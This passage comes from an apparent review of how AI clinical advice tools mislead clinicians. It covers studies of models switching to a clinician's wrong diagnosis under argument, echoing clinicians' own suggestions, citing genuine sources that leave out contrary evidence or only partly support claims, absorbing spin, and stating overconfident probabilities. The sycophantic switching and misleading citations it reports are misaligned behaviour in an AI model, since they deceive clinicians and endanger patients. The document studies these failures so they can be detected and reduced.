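| Journal cases | GPT-5, most reasoning | Answer with argument | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |

The exam-question rates come from *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* and the journal-case rates from Lopez and colleagues. The ratio of 16 is imprecise because it is based on only about ten wrong switches. Still, GPT-4o's agreement is generally weaker evidence that a clinician is right when the clinician has argued harder. On the journal cases, a clinician who was 60% sure of being right should have been only about 61% sure after GPT-4o changed its answer to agree.

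GPT-4o probably did worse on the journal cases because the journal's experts had found the wrong diagnoses there hard to dismiss. The exam result was an average over all four wrong options, including implausible ones. Clinicians' real mistakes are more likely to be plausible, so the journal cases are probably the better guide to how GPT-4o would respond to them.

A model with a good ratio can still be too resistant to correction. GPT-5 with the most reasoning rarely accepted a wrong challenge, but it also rejected about three-quarters of the right ones, so it would usually reject a clinician's valid correction.

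A test can also vary the clinician's reliability. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, GPT-4o accepted 3.4% of correct challenges from a physician who had supposedly been wrong in all nine earlier cases, and 59.1% from one who had been right in all nine. Switches to a wrong answer also rose, from 0.6% to 12.0%. Giving more weight to a physician with a better record is partly reasonable, but the challenges did not have to include a new clinical finding. A fuller test would add challenges that do, because a model should respond to a new symptom or test result whoever reports it.

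### Whether the echo misleads clinicians

These experiments show models changing their answers, but they do not show that this makes clinicians more confident in a mistake. Lopez and colleagues say they did not measure how the models' behaviour affects human decisions.

The trial by Everett and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an AI repeats a clinician's own suggestions. Seventy physicians in the United States worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while others gave their own first and then entered it into the tool, which was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first.

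In a survey afterwards, 96% of one group and 97% of the other agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. Everett and colleagues also found that the AI repeated physicians' own suggestions, but they did not test whether this caused the reported rise in confidence, or whether physicians with wrong lists became surer of them.

The physicians who went first still scored higher with the tool (82%) than without it (75%). Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better on those decisions (p = 0.026), though the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. This may be because an AI that had not seen the physician's list contributed more new ideas, or because these physicians read the AI's output before they formed a view. The trial cannot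 separate the two explanations.

When a physician and an AI agree on a wrong diagnosis, neither has necessarily influenced the other. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who could see a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. When the suggestion was hidden, physicians still matched it in 19 of 47. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and the matches made without seeing the suggestion suggest that some cases mislead both physicians and software.

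In other trials, the AI advice could not repeat a clinician's own suggestion. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study that predates language-model tools, general practitioners received fictitious AI readings of skin lesions. Wrong readings lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 24 points but raised the doctors' confidence by 5.7 points. By contrast, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* gave clinicians fixed suggestions, and the clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one.

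An experiment could close this gap by having every physician record a diagnosis and a confidence level, then randomly assigning whether the tool receives that diagnosis before it replies. All the physicians would read the reply at the same point. If physicians with wrong diagnoses gained more confidence when the tool had received their diagnosis than when it had not, the echo of their own suggestion would be the likely cause.

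Clinicians can limit anchoring by forming a view before they consult the tool, and they can leave that view out of their question. When a model conforms easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting its independent list first. If the clinician shares a view, admitting doubt may help. Adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered the correct diagnoses that GPT-5 had lost after it was given a wrong list. However, neither this statement nor the other prompts tested reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

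## Selective evidence and citations that appear to support a wrong answer

A clinician who asks a question without revealing their own view can still get a one-sided answer, because they see only the studies and findings that the tool cites. Selective evidence is accurate but omits studies or findings that count against the answer. It is harder to catch than an invented reference because every citation can be genuine.

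### Four ways a citation can fail

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the results of a trial in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed on earlier hormone treatment. It identifies the two drugs only as treatment A and comparator B. The trial mainly measured how long each drug held off the cancer, and the difference was not significant. The rate of progression on A was 0.92 times the rate on B (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). In each group, 17.5% of the women responded to treatment. Among those who did, the response lasted a median of 19.0 months on A and 10.8 months on B.

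Suppose an oncologist asks whether treatment A controls a cancer better than treatment B, and an AI tool answers that it does. The trial in this example doesn't justify that answer, but the tool could still make it look supported in four ways. Both the trial and the guideline passage below are hypothetical.

| Failure | What the tool cites | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A trial that nobody ran, in which A beat B | Searching for the title |
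| Real source, false report | The real trial, with the claim that A significantly delayed progression | Reading the trial's main result |
| Right topic, no proof | A guideline passage that lists A as an option after hormone treatment | Asking whether the passage would read the same if B were just as good |
| Contrary evidence left out | The real trial, with the statement that responses lasted 19.0 months on A and 10.8 on B | Reading the other results and looking for other trials |

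Only the last row is selective evidence. The figures of 19.0 and 10.8 months are correct, but they describe about 70 of the 400 women. The tool left out the result for progression and the fact that deaths were slightly more frequent on A (35.4% against 33.5%). An oncologist who checked the sentence against the paper would find it true.

Most citation checks would miss selective evidence. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes an automated checker with codes for citations that are fabricated, misrepresented, irrelevant or too vague to trace. A checker that starts from the citations on the screen can't detect a study the tool never cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that the usual display of citations often settles only whether a source exists, leaving open whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended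 action.

### The CORA study

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* provides the most detailed evidence on how physicians use citations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested CORA, a retrieval-augmented dermatology tool that searched 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook for each question. A language model checked whether the passages were sufficient and rewrote the search if they weren't, for up to three rounds. Llama-4 Scout, which hospitals can run on their own computers, then answered from the ten best passages and listed the ones it had used.

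Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 paired decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The researchers told them to judge support separately from whether they thought CORA was right, and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that prestigious titles could not influence the physicians.

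Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

CORA therefore helped far more often than it hurt. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions, so the physicians, like Spitzer's radiologists, would have scored higher by copying the tool every time.

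The more worrying result concerns cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Case | No citation judged supportive | At least one citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

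Overall, physicians adopted right advice in 64.3% of cases (relative AI reliance) and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% (relative self-reliance), but their behaviour depended strongly on the citations. When they found no citation supportive, they gave up their own answer in 34% of cases where CORA was right and 8% where it was wrong, so they told good advice from bad fairly well. When they found a citation supportive, they gave up their own answer in 77% of cases where CORA was right and 65% where it was wrong, so they told good advice from bad much less well.

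Physicians abandoned 17 of the 23 overturned answers when CORA was wrong. By subtraction, the physician and CORA had agreed on the right answer in the other six, and the physician changed it anyway. This happened in about 1% of the cases where both were right at first, so these six changes may be slips. At most 17 of the changes therefore count as harmful reversals.

Deferring to an answer with a supportive citation was usually sensible. Among the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority thought the citation supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when a majority did not. In the disagreements above, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where the physician saw support. When physicians saw no support, caution preserved 23 of their own right answers but also led them to reject 33 right answers from CORA.

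### Whether the citations caused the reversals

The study can't establish that a citation that appears to support a wrong answer makes physicians abandon the right one. Chanda and colleagues describe their estimates of harm as imprecise and observational.

Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer and just before deciding whether to change their own. A physician already convinced by the answer might read a passage generously, and one who was sure the answer was wrong might find fault with the same passage. The rating would then reflect persuasion rather than cause it. The instruction to judge support separately may have reduced this problem, but is hard to follow perfectly.

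Harder cases could also produce both effects. When two skin diseases look alike, a guideline passage about one will often fit the other, so it can appear to support the wrong diagnosis. A physician who had picked the right diagnosis might have been close to guessing, and would have given it up easily with or without a citation.

The groups contain only 23 and 25 decisions, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference because the confidence intervals are far apart (17.2% to 52.6% with perceived support, 79.2% to 100% without). Those intervals adjust only for each physician making several decisions, not for several physicians answering the same question, which happened with most questions. One especially misleading passage could account for two or three of the 15 reversals that followed a supportive rating.

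The study's most important limitation here is that it had no condition without citations, so it cannot show that citations caused any persuasive errors. Physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where CORA was wrong, but the rate if they had seen only CORA's answer is unknown. If it had also been 35%, the citations would have changed which right answers physicians gave up without adding to the total. It could even have been higher, since a visibly weak citation may warn a physician off a bad answer.

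Seeing each question a second time seems to have done little by itself to improve the physicians' answers. All 110 corrections came in cases where CORA was right, and none came in the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both initially wrong. Those cases may have involved the hardest questions, though, and CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged physicians from choosing a better one.

Experiments on trust make a causal effect more plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised comparison in which clinicians trusted recommendations substantially more when they were broken down into single claims, each linked to a guideline. The first study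 used non-experts, and neither result shows whether people made worse decisions when the advice was wrong.

Chanda and colleagues propose settling the question by varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately. Physicians would see right and wrong answers, each with a citation that supports it, a citation that only matches its topic, a citation that contradicts it, or no citation. The most useful comparison would be between wrong answers with on-topic citations and the same wrong answers with none. Any extra acceptance in the first group would be a direct measure of persuasive error.

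An outdated guideline can fully support a wrong answer, and so can a passage quoted without the exception on the next page. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no source could truly have supported CORA's answer when it was wrong. Some of the 23 supportive ratings may have been accurate judgements of the text on the screen. To pair a wrong answer with true support in the design above, researchers would have to use evidence of this kind, and the experiment would then also show whether selective evidence misleads physicians more than evidence that is merely on topic.

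The study used only questions for which CORA had rated its evidence sufficient, 45.5% of the full set, so we can probably learn little from it about searches that find too little evidence. A tool that answers every question would presumably cite more passages that match the topic but don't support the answer.

### How often citations support the claims beside them

In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, a system that uses a language model to check whether the web sources cited in a medical answer support what it says. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, report its main result as half or more of the responses not being fully supported. A long response can fail this test because of one unsupported detail, so the result doesn't mean that half of all the statements were unsupported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that retrieval did not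 remove the problem of incomplete support.

Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked 222 questions that the guidelines could answer, and told the models to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Eleven models attached accurate quotations to at least 90% of their claims. But the quotations fully supported between 13.2% and 78.3% of claims, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5, a recent Anthropic model, attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

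Usually the quotation covered only part of the claim. In one answer, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, and the quotation mentioned the aspirin but not the 12 weeks. Less often, the model's recommendation was stronger than the guideline's, or extended to patients the passage did not cover. Outright contradiction occurred in only two of about 7,000 claims with quotations.

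When another model searched the guideline sections for better quotations, the supported share rose from 37.1% to 85.1%, so the lower figure does not mean that Claude Opus 5 made up the rest. Most of the evidence was in the guidelines, but the answer did not quote it. A clinician who reads the quotation and checks no further may still trust an unsupported detail, such as a dose or a starting date, because the quotation supports another part of the same sentence.

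The results for ordinary web search are worse. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its search results and are written for the general public. They put more than 3,600 health questions to Google and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). In one case, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

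Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between how well an Overview's statements matched their sources and its score on criteria written by physicians. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. In the CORA study, by contrast, supportive citations were a good sign that the answer was right. A likely reason is that CORA's model was instructed to use only the passages it had retrieved, whereas Google's model may write largely from what it learned in training and attach sources afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues could not tell whether Google's model does this. A clinician who has learned how reliably citations indicate a correct answer in one tool should not assume that they are equally reliable in another.

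There is less evidence about tools in clinical use. Most of it concerns OpenEvidence and addresses whether the references exist more than what they prove. Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabricated references but found attribution errors in three abstracts. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven early studies, also reports that the tool avoided fabricated citations, but that its accuracy varied in complex cases. A pharmacy paper by Wilson and colleagues found errors in how OpenEvidence summarises its sources, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a health librarians' association.

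In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked on OpenEvidence, without knowing which tool had written each answer. They rated the specialised clinical tool above its competitors on accuracy, source quality and verifiability. This is good evidence that physicians prefer its answers, but weaker evidence that the citations support the claims, because a physician can rate an answer as easy to verify without verifying it. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security, but they mostly described checking whether the source was reliable.

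### How contrary evidence goes missing

None of these support rates measures omission. A tool could score 100% by quoting one favourable trial perfectly and ignoring three unfavourable ones.

Contrary evidence can be lost during the search. CORA's model, for example, received ten passages per question, so a contrary finding in the eleventh would never have reached it. Evidence can also be lost while the model writes the answer. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* cites an experiment in which contradictory documents lowered the accuracy of retrieval-augmented answers by up to 20%. The models blended the conflicting findings into one answer that didn't mention the conflict. The article recommends ranking retrieved studies by design, size and credibility, which would help when the contrary study is the better one, but not if the tool then cited only the top-ranked study.

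Omission is common. When Agnoli and colleagues scored Google's Overviews for accuracy, 89% of the points lost were for missing content and 11% for false statements. Much of the missing content was probably ordinary advice and warnings rather than trials that contradicted the answer.

### Spin in the cited papers

Sometimes the omission begins in the paper itself. Researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. For instance, when a trial fails on its main measure, the paper may emphasise a favourable secondary or subgroup result, or state a conclusion that the numbers don't support.

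The breast cancer abstract is a real example. The trial did not find that A delayed progression, but the abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results "slightly favoring" it. It did not give the number of deaths. A tool that repeated this conclusion and cited the abstract would pass every check of citation support, because the source exists and contains those words.

*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that manual audits found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed on their main measure, depending on the field. The range is partly a matter of judgement, since reviewers can disagree about what counts as spin. Reading the full article is not a reliable way to avoid it. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covered 93 trials and found spin in 57% of the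 abstracts and 67% of the main texts.

Boutron and colleagues showed in a 2014 randomised trial that spin sways experts. They took 30 abstracts with spin from cancer trials that had failed on their main measures and rewrote each one without it, keeping the length about the same and masking the treatment names. Clinicians and cancer researchers then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Their ratings averaged 0.71 points higher for abstracts with spin. They also rated those trials as less rigorous, so some may have sensed a problem and been swayed anyway.

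Yun and colleagues gave the same abstracts and questions to 22 language models. Spin raised the models' ratings of benefit by an average of 3.38 points, nearly five times its effect on the experts, and it affected every model more than it affected the experts. Recognising spin did not protect the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, correctly said whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, but spin still raised its ratings more than it raised the experts'.

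The two versions of an abstract can differ in facts as well as wording. The rewritten breast cancer abstract, for example, includes the deaths. A careful reader could reasonably rate the two versions a little differently, so the 3.38 points are not purely a framing effect. Models may also use a ten-point scale more freely than people do. Neither explanation seems likely to account for a gap this large, since the experts read the same pairs.

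Yun and colleagues then tested whether spin remains in summaries, which are closer to what clinicians see. All 22 models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and three of the models rated the treatments from the rewrites. Ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. This is good evidence that the spin carried over into the summaries, but not that summarizing made it worse. Spin strongly affects the three rating models, and no clinician or patient rated the summaries, so the effect on a human reader could be much smaller.

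When Yun and colleagues told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average effect of spin on the ratings fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. In one pair of abstracts about cervical screening, GPT-4o Mini had rated the benefit at 7 with spin and 3 without. With the new instruction, it rated them 4 and 2. The instruction helped less in a second test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, where GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be less affected by spin. A developer could easily check by giving a current tool the same pairs of abstracts and comparing its recommendations.

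## Overconfident wording and stated probabilities

A clinician without time to open the citations may judge an answer by how sure the tool sounds. This works only if the tool sounds surer when it is more likely to be right. Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches the share of answers at that confidence that are right. If a tool labels 100 answers "90% certain" and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

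### Expected calibration error and what it hides

Researchers often reduce calibration to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its direction. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

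ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that are right, and confₘ is their average stated confidence. Suppose the tool above also labels 100 answers "60% certain" and 60 of them are right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0, or 10 points.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide dangerous overconfidence. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 questions and attaches 90% confidence to every answer. It gets 855 of 900 typical cases right (95%) but only 45 of 100 atypical ones (45%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its stated confidence, so its ECE is zero even though it is overconfident by 45 percentage points on atypical cases.

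The same tool's confidence never changes, so it also can't help the clinician decide which answers to doubt. Researchers separately measure how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

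### Internal probability, stated number and prose

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities that a language model gives the letters A to D as its next piece of text, and scale them to add up to 100%. The result is the model's internal probability for its answer. In free text, this probability is harder to interpret because it also depends on how the answer is worded.

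A stated number, such as "85% confident", is text the model generates, and it need not match the model's internal probability. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which give an explicit probability for every prediction.

Prose conveys certainty even without a number. In the chest-pain case, the phrase "highly consistent with" did so, and an unqualified statement can do the same.

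*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal probabilities with their stated probabilities on exam questions with the correct option removed. GPT-4o's averages were close, at 88.3% internal and 86.3% stated. LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, stated 97.0% on average when its internal probability was 28.0%, just above the 25% that would mean no preference among four options.

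### Measurements on clinical questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 100 in each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they prompted the model a second time to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Right answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
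| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident, so accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this error is noise. On 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would have an average ECE of at least 2.4 points. Noise could account for much of the error on skin questions, but not on social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues did not control for question difficulty, which may explain part of the difference between specialties.

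They also write that an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10 points means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. This doesn't follow, because a tool that always gives a probability of 60% and is right half the time has the same ECE, yet none of its errors are made with high confidence.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues found an even larger difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 500 questions from the same exam bank. GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time with an average stated confidence of 80.9%, while GPT-4o was right 78.4% of the time with an average of 90.9%. Wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80% made up 3.4% of GPT-5's answers and 18.0% of GPT-4o's. Mistral-7B, another small open model, was right half the time with an average stated confidence of 98.7%.

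*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives a possible clinical example of local overconfidence. The tested model was usually right and slightly underconfident. But when signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease appeared alongside conflicting signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%. Nine trials are too few to establish that the model was overconfident in this condition. If the trials were independent, a model that was right 73% of the time would get four or fewer right about 7% of the time, and this was the worst of several conditions.

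Within the GPT-5 family, larger models were better calibrated. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found no such benefit among open models that answer questions about medical images. All the models it tested were overconfident.

Results for earlier models are now mostly of historical interest. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found a calibration error above 30 points for GPT-3.5 but below 10 for GPT-4o. Internal probabilities predicted correct answers better than stated confidence did, though only very slightly for GPT-4o. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found almost no relationship between stated certainty and accuracy (a correlation of at most 0.124).

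The more recent exam results are better, but they come from models released in 2025 or earlier answering four-option multiple-choice questions. They are weak evidence of how well the newest models are calibrated when a clinician types in a messy case.

### How readers judge confidence from text

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right. They saw the model's explanation but not the model's internal probability for the answer. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (an older Google model) and GPT-4o.

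The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations failed to convey most of the information in the probabilities. Readers also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so a reader who reasonably expected a model to be right most of the time would have overestimated its accuracy. The choice of questions can't explain the readers' low AUCs, which depend only on how they ranked the answers.

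Steyvers and colleagues then varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. Readers trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a statement of confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the bare answers had nine. The extra reasons in the long explanations didn't help readers spot errors, so they didn't justify the greater trust. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers.

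Readers can treat an answer as confident even when it includes no expression of confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), readers relied on answers beginning "I would answer it's" 68% of the time, the same rate as for "I'm fairly sure it's". The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases are weak evidence.

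*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment on hedges. In it, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search tool, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

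| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy, mainly by making people less likely to follow wrong answers. But people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The AI was right only half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that people would be better off without an accurate AI.

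Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than general ones. General hedges did not significantly improve accuracy, but the accuracy of the two hedged groups did not differ significantly either. The exploratory results suggest that general hedges may have more effect on the answers they introduce. When the AI was wrong, a general hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, and a first-person hedge raised it from 43.6% to 52.0%. The first-person group was warier of answers without hedges, perhaps because "I'm not sure" lowered its opinion of the whole tool, and it was less keen to use the tool again. If a tool hedged only when it was likely to be wrong, designers would want each hedge to lower trust in the answer it introduces without changing trust in the others.

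More detailed displays of uncertainty are not necessarily better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 participants the same medical answers with uncertainty marked for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and marking each step made them less likely to check outside sources. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

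None of these experiments was designed to test clinicians, and the closest studies of physicians are small. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed software that outlines diseased areas on MRI scans. When the software displayed its uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. They may have directed their attention better, or they may have checked less. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians judged whether to trust an AI's diagnoses. Their own diagnoses were correct in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46.0% for ten physicians who did not make this judgement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

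### Whether tools should state their uncertainty

Statements of uncertainty usually help only if they are more common, or stronger, when the answer is wrong. Kim's study was an exception: random hedges helped participants because the AI was wrong so often that they benefited from being more suspicious of all its answers. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

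Developers can train models to choose these words better. In *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), training reduced the share of diagnoses that were wrong but labelled high-confidence from 17.4% to 3.1%, in a test of 50 cases with five runs each. After training, diagnoses labelled high-confidence were right 82.2% of the time, which implies that only about one in six diagnoses received that label. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using the label less often. But accuracy also rose steadily from low to medium to high confidence, so the labels were informative.

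Readers also need a way to act on the doubt an AI expresses. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, and found that readers were better at judging whether these answers were right. Their own choices on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. Across the experiments, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A physician who doubts a diagnosis can examine the patient again or order a scan, so stated doubt could be more useful in a hospital than it was in these experiments.

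A persuasive explanation can make a physician more confident than the stated probability justifies. Suppose a well-calibrated tool gives a 60% probability of a heart attack after accounting for the patient's troponin and electrocardiogram, then explains how both findings fit the diagnosis. If the physician treats this explanation as new evidence that doubles the odds, the odds rise from 1.5 to 3 and the probability from 60% to 75%. The physician has counted the findings twice, since the 60% already included them.

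The explanation can also contradict the hedge. Steyvers and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to express uncertainty about an answer to a question about two colliding carts. Its explanation began with a statement that it was not completely sure, but ended by confirming that the answer was right.

Experiments give this idea mixed support. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, explanations made 308 participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, so readers may stay more doubtful when the reason for doubt appears within the explanation itself. Reasons also seemed to reduce the protection that probabilities gave Khanna's medical students, though that evidence is weak. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* suggests that a supportive citation can also make physicians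 less cautious. In contrast, participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* were slightly less confident in their decisions when the AI was less certain, and the drop was no smaller when they also saw an explanation.

Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements for tools to express uncertainty, at least until there is more research. This seems right for clinical tools, because developers could easily meet such a requirement by adding a standard phrase to every answer, which would give the clinician no information about the case.

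### When a tool should decline to answer

A radiologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes that advisory tools withhold recommendations below a confidence threshold. Clinicians would then have fewer but more reliable suggestions to check.

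The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Let B be the benefit of a right answer and H the harm of a wrong one, each compared with giving no answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the tool should answer only when:

p > H / (B + H)

The threshold for answering is 75% if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much. Boie and colleagues point out that there is no universal threshold, because avoiding more wrong answers also means withholding more right ones.

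The 75% threshold doesn't work if the tool is overconfident. A tool that reports 90% certainty but is right 70% of the time would pass the threshold and answer questions it should leave alone. Developers would therefore need to check calibration on the kinds of cases where mistakes do the most harm, because good average calibration could hide overconfidence in those cases.

To test whether models would decline to answer, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 chose it 19.2% of the time. But the questions still contained all their original information, so a model that had worked out the missing answer could reasonably have considered the new option false. GPT-5 also stated lower confidence than GPT-4o (an average of 69.1%, compared with 86.3%) and gave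 wrong answers with high confidence less often (on 18.6% of questions, compared with 42.8%).

A second test has a similar weakness. The researchers added warnings that clinical details might be missing, and they treat the models' steady confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the warnings did not remove any details, and GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed (82.8% without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one), so a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence about the same. A better test would delete a decisive finding from the case and check whether the model's confidence fell.

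The chest-pain case has this kind of gap, since the physician never mentioned the pain between the man's shoulder blades. A tool that declined to name a diagnosis would have avoided giving wrong advice, but the physician might still have gone ahead with the anticoagulant. Asking whether the pain had moved would have been more useful, because the answer would have pointed to the torn aorta.

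## How to audit explanations against known decision-making biases

Before clinicians rely on a tool, a hospital can check it for these problems by giving it cases designed to expose particular biases. Psychologists have described many biases in doctors, and each leads to a predictable mistake. Someone who anchors, for example, may reach a different diagnosis when the same facts arrive in a different order. An evaluator can give the tool the case in both orders and compare the answers.

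### Biased reasoning and biasing explanations

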